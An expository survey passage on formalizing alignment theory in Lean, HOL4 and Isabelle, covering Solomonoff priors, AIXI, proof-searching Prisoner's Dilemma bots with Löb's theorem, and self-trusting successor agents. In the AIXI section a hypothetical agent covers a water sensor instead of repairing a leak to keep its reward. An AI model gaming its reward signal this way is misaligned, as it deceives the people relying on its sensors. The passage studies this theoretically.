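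*Solomonoff induction* calls the choice of universal machine inconsequential up to a constant, but the constant can be large enough to reverse any particular comparison. For any string a and universal prefix-free machine V, we can build a machine U that outputs a on the ten programs 0, 10, 110 and so on, up to nine 1s followed by a 0. When a program begins with ten 1s, U runs the rest of it on V. U is still universal, because every program for V works on U with ten 1s added to the front. But under U, a has a weight of at least 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1024 = 1023/1024, and all other strings together have at most 1/1024.

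Even the answer to a yes-or-no question can depend on the choice of universal machine. Call a string random if no program shorter than the string outputs it. One such question is whether a polynomial-time program that can look up which strings are random can solve the halting problem. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length.) Earlier work had shown that it can for some universal machines. Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, constructs another universal machine for which it can't. As in the example above, programs with a fixed prefix run as they would on an ordinary universal machine, and Milovanov chooses what the remaining programs output. The Lean library includes a proof of this result.

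The statement "there is a universal machine for which random strings solve the halting problem in polynomial time" is true, but so is the same statement with "do not solve". A prize statement on this question therefore has to fix a particular machine or, if the answer shouldn't depend on the machine, say "for every universal machine". In the second case, the statement must hold even for machines that contestants construct to refute it.

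Catt notes that exactly one function satisfies the HOL4 formalization's definition of the plain universal machine. This fixes the machine, but the resulting complexities still depend on how HOL4 numbers the terms of the λ-calculus and on how programs are encoded. A program that applies a function whose number takes k bits is 2k + 2 bits long, plus the length of the input. A theorem that one string is simpler than another on this machine could hold only because of these conventions.

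The word "universal" also has two meanings. In HOL4, a universal machine must be able to simulate any function by adding a fixed prefix to its input. Milovanov requires only that the machine's complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant, a property often called optimality. A machine can be optimal without being universal in the HOL4 sense. For example, let V be universal in the HOL4 sense, and let W be a machine that runs a program p of V when it receives 0p if p has odd length and 10p if p has even length. W's programs are at most two bits longer than V's, so W is optimal. But all of W's programs have even length, so no fixed prefix works for inputs of both odd and even length.

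The difference also matters for priors. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved in 2011 that some machines of the weaker kind produce semimeasures that are not Solomonoff priors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), summarizing the result, notes that these semimeasures have the same optimality properties as Solomonoff's. Replacing "universal" with "optimal" in a theorem therefore enlarges the set of priors it has to cover.

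### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Solomonoff proved that when a computable probability measure generates a sequence, the squared differences between M's predictions of the next symbol and the true probabilities have a finite expected sum over all time. The predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

The proof relies mainly on domination, which means that if a machine T has a description of k bits, M gives every string at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that T gives it. In the simplest case, T always produces the same infinite sequence, so M gives every beginning of that sequence a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ. The product of the probabilities M gives to each correct next symbol therefore never falls below 2⁻ᵏ. Each time M gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most k times, however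 long the sequence continues.

The Lean library probably includes some form of the convergence theorem. Its June description already listed domination lemmas, and the current one lists Solomonoff induction as formalized, but neither states the theorem. The usual theorem gives convergence with probability 1, which allows exceptions. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik showed that for some universal semimeasures, the exceptions include sequences that are random by the standard definition. An author who wanted convergence on every random sequence therefore could not rely on the usual theorem alone.

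The current description does state such a result for a different predictor. After observing x, this predictor chooses the computable measure Q with the lowest value of 3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x), which penalizes both complexity and poor fit. Suppose "fair coin" has complexity 10 and "always heads" has complexity 20. After n heads, the first scores 30 + n and the second scores 60, so "always heads" has the lower score once n exceeds 30. Milovanov's library proves that the predictions converge to those of every computable source on that source's random sequences, and that the expected sum of squared errors is finite. No probability is missing, because the predictor always chooses a proper measure, but like M it is uncomputable.

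### What AIXI would need

AIXI extends Solomonoff's prior from sequences to environments that react to actions. Let h be the history so far, and let ξ(e | h, a) be the probability that the prior, updated on h, gives to the observation and reward e after action a. In a version with discount factor γ, the best achievable value satisfies

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) · (r(e) + γ · V(hae)),

where the sum runs over all e, r(e) is the reward in e, and hae is the history after the new step. AIXI picks an action that attains the maximum.

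No formalization of AIXI seems to exist. Catt named it in 2022 as a goal that would require Solomonoff induction and a formal theory of general reinforcement learning. An author who wanted to write the definition today would need at least:

- a class of interactive programs that must answer each action before they see the next one, since otherwise an observation could depend on a future action;
- a mixture of all these programs, with a proof that it dominates each of them;
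- a decision about the missing probability, including what reward the agent gets if its environment stops responding;
- a discount factor or a time limit that keeps total reward finite;
- a proof that a best action exists, and a rule for ties;
- a universal machine.

Two of these parts exist, but in different proof assistants. If actions and observations are countable, we can treat histories as states, as we did for partial observation, and the missing probability as an extra observation. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's theorem then gives an optimal policy when there are finitely many actions and rewards are bounded. That theorem is in Isabelle and the largest formal theory of universal priors is in Lean, so somebody would have to redo one of them in the other system.

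The author would also need theorems to test the definition, and Catt suggests the self-optimizing theorem. Roughly, if a single policy does as well as possible in the long run in every environment of some class, then so does an agent that maximizes expected reward over a mixture of those environments.

The choice of machine matters even more for AIXI than for prediction. For the agent that can either repair a leak in a basement or cover the water sensor, a rigged machine can give prior probability 1023/1024 to an environment that looks exactly like the real one until the agent repairs the leak, after which every reward is 0. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and covering the sensor always earns a total of 0.5 in that environment, then covering the sensor is worth at least 0.49 and repairing the leak at most about 0.001. The agent covers the sensor and never learns that it was wrong, because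 only a repair could refute its belief. Its predictions of what it observes can be perfect throughout, so the convergence theorem doesn't help. Jan Leike and Hutter used priors of this kind in 2015 to make AIXI follow a policy of their choice for as long as that policy kept earning enough reward.

A prize statement about "AIXI" that doesn't specify the universal machine could therefore be about an agent with almost any behaviour. An author could instead require a result to hold for every universal machine, but then a claim that AIXI eventually repairs the leak would be false.

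### Running time

The Solomonoff prior ignores how long a program takes to run. Statements about agents that people could build need a limit on running time, as does logical induction, whose traders must run in polynomial time. Formalizing such a limit takes more than a definition of computability. It also requires counting steps in a particular model of computation and proving that combining fast programs gives another fast program.

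Catt observes that most formal work on running time has concerned particular algorithms and data structures, not general classes of problems. The most notable exceptions are in Rocq. Yannick Forster, Fabian Kunze and Marc Roth proved that a version of the λ-calculus gives reasonable measures of time and memory, and almost all of their proof is checked. The bibliography of *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) also lists a 2021 Rocq proof of the Cook-Levin theorem. By this theorem, a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a logical formula has a solution would give one for solving every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

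In Lean, Mathlib defines polynomial-time computation on Turing machines but has little theory about it. Milovanov's library adds machines with limited resources and several complexity classes. It uses them to prove that if a decidable problem reduces in polynomial time to the random strings of every optimal prefix-free machine, then the problem can be solved with exponential memory. The theorem requires a reduction for every such machine because a single specially constructed machine could otherwise provide a counterexample.

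Some researchers avoid unrestricted programs. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, Mayer (2026) studies measures that Vanessa Kosoy introduced as possible tractable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity. One describes a string by individual symbols and by copies from one evenly spaced set of positions to a later one. The string 010101… has size 3 under this measure because its first symbol is 0, its second is 1, and every later symbol equals the one two places before it. Kosoy gave a polynomial-time predictor whose number of mistakes is at most proportional to this size times the logarithm of the string's length.

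A second measure builds strings by interleaving shorter ones. Kosoy had shown that the copying measure exceeds it by at most a factor of order n^(1/3) for strings of length n, and asked whether this bound could be improved. Mayer proves that the best possible exponent is 1/4 and that the factor is at most 2n^(1/4). AI systems found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, and Mayer checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The Lean proofs compare the two measures but don't cover the running time of Kosoy's predictor.

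The gap between checked theorems and standard computation is larger in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026). Its Lean project uses no "sorry" and adds no axioms. It proves results about agents with access to an oracle, a device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer by itself. But these theorems are about the project's own evaluator, and the paper lists the connection to standard oracle machines as unproved, along with other results that would link its definitions to the usual theory. Someone has to prove that the two models agree before the theorems can be used for a prize about standard oracle machines.

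## Can agents that reason about each other's proofs be formalized?

The predictor in the earlier model of Newcomb's problem can't search for a proof about the agent's source code. Some of the best-known results in alignment theory are about programs that search for such proofs about each other. Stating these results requires definitions of agents and provability, and also of proof length if the programs must halt. Lean now has definitions of all three, but the answer to at least one open problem depends on the details an author chooses.

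### Programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets the payoffs at 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so two players who choose independently both defect.

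This changes if the players submit programs that read each other's source code before they act. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program, now known as CliqueBot, that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, but if one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that CliqueBot refuses to cooperate even with a program that differs from it only in formatting.

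FairBot, which Mihály Bárász and colleagues introduced in 2014, bases its choice on what its opponent does rather than on how the opponent's code is written. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements about programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

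When FairBot meets a copy of itself, each program looks for a proof about the other's action, which depends on the other's own search for a proof. The two copies cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty what a version of FairBot would do in this situation, and around 95% expected the search to fail and the program to defect.

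### Löb's theorem

The notation ⊢ φ means that PA proves the sentence φ. The formula □φ is the sentence of arithmetic which states that some number encodes a PA proof of φ, so it can itself appear in PA proofs. By Löb's theorem, if ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ.

The proof needs three facts about □, called the provability conditions:

- If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ.
- ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

It also needs a sentence Ψ that refers to its own provability, with ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ). Such a sentence exists by the fixed-point lemma of arithmetic. Suppose ⊢ □φ → φ.

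1. By the choice of Ψ, ⊢ Ψ → (□Ψ → φ).
2. The first condition puts a □ in front of this whole sentence, and the second, used twice, distributes it: ⊢ □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □φ).
3. The third condition gives ⊢ □Ψ → □□Ψ, so ⊢ □Ψ → □φ.
4. With the assumption, ⊢ □Ψ → φ.
5. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines Ψ, so ⊢ Ψ.
6. By the first condition, ⊢ □Ψ, and step 4 then gives ⊢ φ.

To apply this to FairBot, let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves φ, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so φ is true. PA can verify this reasoning, so ⊢ □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ φ, so both copies find a proof of φ and cooperate.

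Löb's theorem requires PA to prove the implication □φ → φ; it is not enough for the implication to be true. If φ is 0 = 1, the implication is true because PA is consistent, but PA does not prove 0 = 1, so the statement "if □φ → φ is true, then ⊢ φ" is false. This case of Löb's theorem is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem can also fail for an ad hoc definition of □. Suppose a programmer makes FairBot search for proofs and refutations of a sentence at the same time and stop at whichever comes first. Let □′φ mean that a proof of φ comes before any refutation of it, a well-known definition due to J. Barkley Rosser. Since PA is consistent, □′φ is true for exactly the same sentences as □φ. But PA refutes 0 = 1 and proves that no proof of 0 = 1 comes before the refutation, so it proves that □′(0 = 1) is false. It therefore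 proves □′(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 without proving 0 = 1. Löb's theorem fails for □′, and so does the argument that FairBot cooperates with itself. Authors can avoid this mistake by using a library that proves the provability conditions for its own □.

Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that uses the same proof system, which the next section discusses.

### Foundation

Lean has such a library. Formalized Formal Logic's *Foundation*, whose main developers are Shogo Saito and Mashu Noguchi, covers first-order logic, arithmetic, both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and provability logic, the logic of □ when it means "is provable". The Formalized Formal Logic book gives the ingredients of the derivation above as Lean statements. This is the fixed-point lemma:

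```lean
theorem LO.FirstOrder.Arith.diagonal (θ : Semisentence ℒₒᵣ 1) :
    T ⊢!. fixpoint θ ⭤ θ/[⌜fixpoint θ⌝]
```

Here θ is any formula with one free variable, and the corner brackets turn a sentence into the number that encodes it. We get Ψ by taking θ(x) to be "if the sentence with number x has a proof in T, then φ".

The theorems hold for any theory T that meets stated conditions. One condition of the first incompleteness theorem is that a simple kind of formula defines the set of T's axioms. Without this condition, T could have every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, and it would then prove or refute every sentence of arithmetic.

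Foundation's developers rarely construct proofs inside PA. To show that PA proves a sentence, they show that the sentence holds in every structure that satisfies the axioms, then apply Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a proof exists. This avoids a great deal of tedious work but doesn't show how long the proof is.

Other proof assistants have parts of the same theory. The Formalized Formal Logic book lists Lawrence Paulson's Isabelle proofs of both incompleteness theorems, Russell O'Connor's work on incompleteness in Rocq, and a completeness proof for provability logic in HOL Light, a relative of HOL4.

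### Agents with unlimited proofs

FairBot's proof search has no limit, so against a program that always defects it would run forever. Bárász and colleagues avoided this by treating such agents as formulas. FairBot's formula is □q, where q means that the opponent cooperates with it. They also found a way to calculate in finite time what these "modal agents" do.

Every sentence that begins with □ counts as true in round 0 of this calculation. In each later round, □q counts as true if q was true in all earlier rounds. FairBot therefore cooperates in round 0 against DefectBot, which always defects. Since "DefectBot cooperates" was false in that round, FairBot defects in every later round. Two FairBots cooperate with each other in every round. The actions the agents settle on are the outcome of the game.

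A. M. Berns has formalized these agents in Lean under the name ModalAgents. Duclaux and colleagues call it the closest earlier work to their own, and note that it has no proof lengths and no evaluator (a definition of how a program runs). ModalAgents can support a statement about what FairBot's formula implies, but a statement about a program that has to stop and act needs a limit on the proof search.

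### Putting a limit on the search

DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot with bounded proof length. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it.

The limit on proof length can change the outcome. Critch and colleagues point out that CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot, because 10 symbols are too few to prove anything about DefectBot. CupodBot(10⁹) has ample room to prove that DefectBot defects, so it defects too.

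To find out what DupocBot does against itself, we need a version of Löb's theorem that limits proof length. Here □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". Let φ[k] be a sentence that depends on k, and suppose the proof system proves that, for all k above some number, □ₖφ[k] implies φ[k]. Then, for all sufficiently large k, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols. If φ[k] is "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)", the condition holds for the same reason as before, so both copies cooperate once k is large enough. Two copies of CupodBot defect, by the same argument with the actions exchanged.

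The system has to prove a single statement about all k. If an author wrote "for every k, the system proves that □ₖφ[k] implies φ[k]" instead, every φ would satisfy the condition, including 0 = 1. For each particular k, the system can go through the finitely many short proofs and confirm that none of them proves 0 = 1. The misstated theorem would then imply that 0 = 1 has a proof.

The bounded theorem exposed an error in Critch and colleagues' own work. Their program DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In an exercise marked "easy", they answer that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. But any short proof that DIMCID defects yields a short proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the "if" part is false, and DIMCID then defects. Duclaux and colleagues combine this with the bounded theorem to show that, for large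 k, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot.

No one knows how large k must be. The argument requires that whenever φ has a proof of n symbols, the system also has a fairly short proof of the sentence "φ has a proof of n symbols". Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of this second proof is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues proved a bound that grows like n¹⁶, which is enough because the argument only uses it for proofs whose length is a power of log k. But even if such a proof had only log₂ k symbols, (log₂ k)¹⁶ would not fall below k until k passed about 3 × 10³². Levine lists finding an explicit and much better bound for some standard system as an open problem.

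Duclaux and others first formalized programs of this kind in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. The paper covers nine programs, which form 45 pairs, counting each program's game against itself. People wrote Lean proofs of all 45 outcomes. An automated pipeline that turns ordinary-language descriptions of strategies into checked theorems then proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again without help. Because the outcomes were already known, this figure mainly measures how well the pipeline finds proofs. It is weaker evidence that the pipeline would correctly formalize a new strategy, since there would be no earlier theorem to check the result against.

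### A complete proof system

The November 2026 paper by Duclaux and colleagues fully specifies its proof system, S. S uses the language of arithmetic plus two constants, c_C for cooperation and c_D for defection. Its axioms are those of PA plus the "action axiom".

(c_C = 0 and c_D = 1) or (c_C = 1 and c_D = 0),

and a second copy of this axiom in which c_C and c_D have changed places.

A proof in S is a tree of steps. Each step adds 1 to the proof's length, plus the number of symbols in its formulas. When a step proves that something exists by giving an example, the symbols in the example count too. This means only finitely many proofs have length at most k. If length counted only the steps, a short proof could contain formulas of any size, and a search with limit k might never end.

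A program in the formalization is a piece of data. In its notation, DupocBot comes out roughly as follows:

```lean
.search k (.plays .opp .self .C) (.const .C) (.const .D)
```

DupocBot is written to search for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent plays C against it, then play C if there is one and D if there isn't. The evaluator is defined by whether such a proof exists and does not run the search, which would take far too long. The theorems are about what DupocBot would do. Whether a practical version could run on an ordinary computer is a separate question, which Critch and colleagues raise.

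If someone accidentally swapped ".opp" and ".self", the program would search for a proof that it itself cooperates. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it would find one for every large k, so it would cooperate with everyone, including DefectBot. The theorem that two copies cooperate would still be true and would look the same, because in that game the program and its opponent are identical. Trying to prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot would reveal the error.

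### What a reader has to check

The formalization has about 159,000 lines of Lean and 11,000 theorems. It contains no "sorry" and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Language models wrote most of it in about two months, while Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and statements. About 96,000 of the lines prove the n¹⁶ bound, which could not have come from the completeness theorem because that theorem gives no proof lengths.

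Duclaux and colleagues name ten definitions as their trusted base. Three concern the logic: the language with its axioms, the length of a proof, and □ₖ. Four encode programs and formulas as numbers and sentences that S can prove things about. The other three specify which sentence a search looks for, which players a simulated program is given, and what each program plays. One file restates all ten over the ordinary natural numbers for readers.

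Foundation supplies first-order arithmetic, the encoding of formulas as numbers, the proof rules and the formula for "d is a proof of x". Without it, an author would have had to write and defend definitions of all of these before defining any agent. Duclaux and colleagues trust Foundation as a library and do not count its definitions among the ten. A reader who wants to take nothing on trust has to inspect those definitions too, along with the programs and the template for outcome theorems. All of this is still a small part of the 159,000 lines.

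### Outcomes that depend on an open problem

The main table covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs. The Lean proofs settle 69 of them, and the remaining nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search fails.

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with AntiBot, a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If AntiBot found such a proof, the conclusion would be true and it would defect, but finding a proof makes it cooperate. So it finds no proof and defects. "AntiBot defects against itself" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

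The same difficulty affects DupocBot's game against CupodTrollBot, a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's and otherwise cooperates. CupodTrollBot always cooperates with DupocBot because its proof search fails. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that a search with the same limit k fails.

If DupocBot finds such a proof, then S also has a proof of roughly k symbols that no proof of up to roughly k symbols leads to a contradiction. Whether S has such short proofs of its own limited consistency is an open problem in logic. The Lean theorem for each of the nine pairs therefore gives two outcomes and the condition that decides between them. The tables by Duclaux and colleagues show the outcome when no short enough proof exists, and mark it as a convention. A prize for proving that DupocBot and CupodTrollBot cooperate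 for all large k would be a prize for solving this open problem, though the prize statement would not mention it. Giving DupocBot a much larger limit than its opponent would avoid the problem, since S can prove that any particular search fails if the proof may be long enough.

Critch and colleagues also asked whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists. PrudentBot cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Unlike FairBot, it therefore defects against CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues answer the question by defining a bounded PrudentBot and working out its outcomes, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with itself, depends on short proofs of failure. The unbounded original cooperates with both FairBot and itself because it runs its second search in a stronger system that assumes PA is consistent. If a prize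 statement asked only for a program with PrudentBot's definition, a contestant could win by writing the program down, so the statement would have to list the outcomes that the program must achieve.

### Swapping cooperation and defection

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot(k) meets CupodBot(k), DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, and listed this as their third open problem. They warned of a gap in the symmetry argument for this outcome. The argument assumes that the two programs play opposite actions because they look like mirror images. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so only the conjectured outcome would remain. The gap arises because the proof checker inside both programs does not swap C and D.

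Duclaux and colleagues close the gap for S by swapping c_C and c_D throughout a proof in S. Each logical step remains valid, and the axioms of PA stay the same because they do not contain these constants. The action axiom becomes its second copy, which is also an axiom. The swap does not change the number of symbols, so a sentence has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when the sentence with the constants swapped does.

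The programs need mirror images as well. Sentences in S can refer to a program only by number, and exchanging c_C and c_D doesn't change ordinary numbers. Suppose DupocBot(k) has number 57 and CupodBot(k) has number 83. Exchanging the constants in "program 83 plays c_C against program 57" gives "program 83 plays c_D against program 57", which is still about CupodBot's action rather than DupocBot's, as we wanted.

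The solution is to give each program a name that contains the constants. Let R(u, w, n) be the number of the program obtained from program n by replacing every action 0 with u and every action 1 with w. DupocBot's name is R(c_C, c_D, 57) and CupodBot's is R(c_D, c_C, 57). If c_C is 0 and c_D is 1, the first name evaluates to 57 and the second to 83. Swapping c_C and c_D turns each name into the other.

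DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot plays C against it, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot plays D against it. With these names, the two sentences are mirror images, so either both programs find a proof or neither does. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot's proof would show that CupodBot cooperates, and S proves only true sentences. So neither finds a proof, and both take their default actions: DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The Lean version of the result holds for every k:

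```lean
theorem outcome_DupocBot_vs_CupodBot :
  OutcomeSpecA .universal (bot DupocBot) (bot CupodBot)
    (some (.D, .C))
```

### Does another proof system give the same answer?

The second copy of the action axiom does not let S prove anything new, because "A or B" and "B or A" imply each other. Duclaux and colleagues explain that they included it so that exchanging the constants never lengthens a proof. Without it, the mirror image of a proof would sometimes need a few extra steps. One program might then find a proof of exactly k symbols while the other failed to find the mirror image because it was slightly longer than k symbols, and the argument would no longer work.

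The action axiom is also weaker than one might expect, because it does not say which action is 0. Most authors would use 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, but exchanging the constants would then turn a true axiom into a false one. The two axioms, the special names and the way of counting symbols together make S treat C and D exactly alike, which Critch and colleagues' proof checker did not do.

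Critch and colleagues did not specify a proof system and assumed only a few general properties, such as being able to write the number k in about log k symbols. These properties are enough for DupocBot to cooperate with itself, but they do not seem to settle its game against CupodBot, because we can build a system that has them and gives a different outcome.

Any sound system (one that proves only true sentences) with these properties can be enlarged by allowing one new kind of line in proofs. For each large enough k, the new line is the sentence "CupodBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)", padded with filler symbols to a length of exactly k symbols, and it needs no justification. When both programs search for proofs in the enlarged system, DupocBot(k) finds this line and cooperates.

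We can show by induction on k that all the new lines are true. Suppose the new lines for smaller numbers are true. The new line for k would take up all k symbols, so if CupodBot(k) found a proof that DupocBot(k) defects, that proof could use only the new lines for smaller numbers, and its conclusion would be true. But DupocBot(k) cooperates, so CupodBot(k) finds no such proof and cooperates, which makes the new line for k true as well. The enlarged system is therefore sound, and in it both programs cooperate.

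If the new lines instead contain the sentence "DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)", the same reasoning shows that both programs defect. A system that treats C and D alike would have to contain both kinds of line or neither. If it contained both, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, so all the new lines would be false.

These systems are artificial, like the rigged universal machines of the previous section, and they cause the same problem for a prize statement. A statement that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates in every sound system would be false. A statement that they do so in some sound system would be true, but so would the same statement about mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues describe their theorem as resolving an open problem for S, so it confirms the conjecture for one carefully chosen system. The transposition argument does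 not apply to PA with cooperation as 0, defection as 1 and ordinary numbers as the names of programs, and the outcome there still needs a proof.

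## Have self-trust and uncertainty about logic been formalized?

An agent that can replace itself has to reason about its successor, which may be smarter. Between 2015 and 2017, two researchers built much of the machinery for this in HOL4 but did not finish the agent that was supposed to use it. Logical induction, the best-known theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved sentences, has apparently not been formalized at all.

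### The obstacle to self-trust

Suppose an agent takes an action only if its proof system, T, proves that the action is safe. It considers replacing itself with a smarter successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't predict what the successor will do, so it needs a general argument that whatever the successor does will be safe because T will have proved it safe. Inferring that an action is safe from T's proof uses a reflection principle, "if T proves φ, then φ is true", where φ says that some action is safe.

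By Löb's theorem, T proves the implication "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it proves φ. If φ says that an unsafe action is safe, and T is sound, then T doesn't prove φ, so it doesn't prove the implication either. The agent therefore can't rule out that its successor will find a proof of φ and take the action. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this the Löbian obstacle.

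*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes one partial solution, descending trust, which uses a chain of ever weaker systems. T₁₀₀ proves the reflection principle for T₉₉, T₉₉ proves it for T₉₈, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, but after 100 replacements the latest agent can't approve another successor this way.

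The post *escaping the loebian obstacle* argues that the obstacle disappears once we allow beliefs outside the logic. An agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe that its logic is sound, even though it can't prove this, and it can extend the same belief to other agents' proofs. This describes fairly well how mathematicians treat each other's work. But a prize for an agent that provably makes only safe replacements requires a proof in some formal system, where the belief must be an axiom or an assumption.

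### HOL inside HOL

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues used HOL4 to describe higher-order logic (HOL) itself. They defined formulas as data, proof rules as a relation on this data, and the meaning of each formula in terms of sets. They proved that every formula derivable by the rules is true in every model. This doesn't show that the logic is consistent, because if there were no models, every formula would count as true in all of them. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL can't prove that it has a model unless it is inconsistent. To test their definitions, Kumar and colleagues proved that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

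Fallenstein and Kumar turned this into a reflection principle in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015). They call the logic that HOL4 runs "outer HOL" and the logic described as data "inner HOL". To get from a proof in inner HOL to the truth of φ in outer HOL, they needed a model in which the inner copy of φ means the same as φ.

Copying the symbols is easy. The inner copy of "Suc x", the successor of x, is a small tree containing the names "Suc" and "x", which have no meaning until a model interprets them. Fallenstein and Kumar use a function called to_inner to represent each outer value by a set, with a different set for each natural number. Their model interprets the inner "Suc" as the function that takes each number's set to the set for the next number.

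A program then works through a formula from its smallest parts upwards and proves that the inner copy's meaning is the set that represents the outer value. Fallenstein and Kumar call the result a certificate theorem. Nobody has to trust this program, because HOL4's kernel checks every certificate. If inner HOL proves the copy of φ, then the copy is true in this model, and by the certificate φ is true as well. Lightly retyped, the result for one example is:

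```
⊢ strongly_inaccessible U(:µ) ∧ U(:ind) ≺ U(:µ) ⇒
    (thyof inner_ctxt, []) |- ⌜∀t. Safe t 0⌝ ⇒
    ∀t. Safe t 0
```

The second line means that inner HOL proves the copy of "∀t. Safe t 0", and the third line is the sentence itself. "Safe" can be any two-place predicate. The program produces such a theorem even for false sentences, and the theorem then implies that inner HOL doesn't prove them.

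The first line assumes a type µ that is larger than "ind", HOL's basic infinite type, and "strongly inaccessible". This means that µ is uncountable and too large to reach from smaller sets, either by taking all subsets of one or by combining fewer than µ of them. HOL can't prove that such a type exists. The earlier work instead assumed a list of set-theoretic axioms that Kumar and colleagues wrote for the purpose. Fallenstein and Kumar proved that these axioms follow from the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, so a reader can now judge this standard, long-studied assumption instead of the list.

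### What the theory had not predicted

According to *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, the implementation ran into difficulties that were not obvious from the theory. The most important came from polymorphism, which lets a constant in HOL have a version for every type. The empty list, for example, has one version for lists of numbers and another for lists of truth values.

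A polymorphic constant has infinitely many versions, so the program builds a model that handles only the versions in the given formula. The model also has to tell these versions apart, which it could not do reliably if to_inner represented two types by the same set. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore label every set with its type.

The universe µ causes a different problem, because it can't be represented inside itself. If a user's formula mentions µ, the program returns a theorem with the assumption that µ is smaller than itself. HOL4 accepts this theorem, but no type satisfies the assumption, so the theorem is useless. Someone who read only the conclusion would think the reflection principle covered the formula.

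### Trusting a whole line of successors

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate repeated replacement with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. If every version has to keep the original replacement mechanism, it is enough to prove once that the mechanism's proof checker is sound. The problem is harder if a new version may change the mechanism, because the new version then needs its own reason to trust the versions after it. The theorem above doesn't provide one, because the new version's proof is in inner HOL, which has only the ordinary axioms, so the proof can't assume an inaccessible cardinal.

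Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. We want Safe(t, v₀) for the first version v₀ and every t. Let LCA(t) mean, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. The first version installs v only if it receives a HOL proof of this sentence:

for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's second reflection principle, an implementation of an idea called model polymorphism, says that if HOL proves this sentence, then

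for every t, LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).

The conclusion is weaker than the sentence itself, since it needs one more cardinal. To see why this is enough, assume LCA(t + 1). Every version v that v₀ permits comes with a proof, so Safe(t, v) holds by the principle. If v₀ also behaves safely until its first update, then Safe(t + 1, v₀) holds, because the first update uses up one of the t + 1 updates. We have shown that LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀). Together with the case t = 0, which requires a direct proof, this gives

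for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v₀).

v₀ requires this sentence of its successors. A successor with the same design can therefore pass the test by the same argument, and so can its own successor.

The final result still depends on LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds in a model of HOL if there is a Mahlo cardinal, which is a much stronger assumption but not an unusual one in set theory. Lean's logic is stronger than HOL because its types form an infinite hierarchy and each level gives an inaccessible cardinal. A Lean author could prove LCA(100), which covers 100 updates, but a single theorem covering every number of updates would still need an extra assumption.

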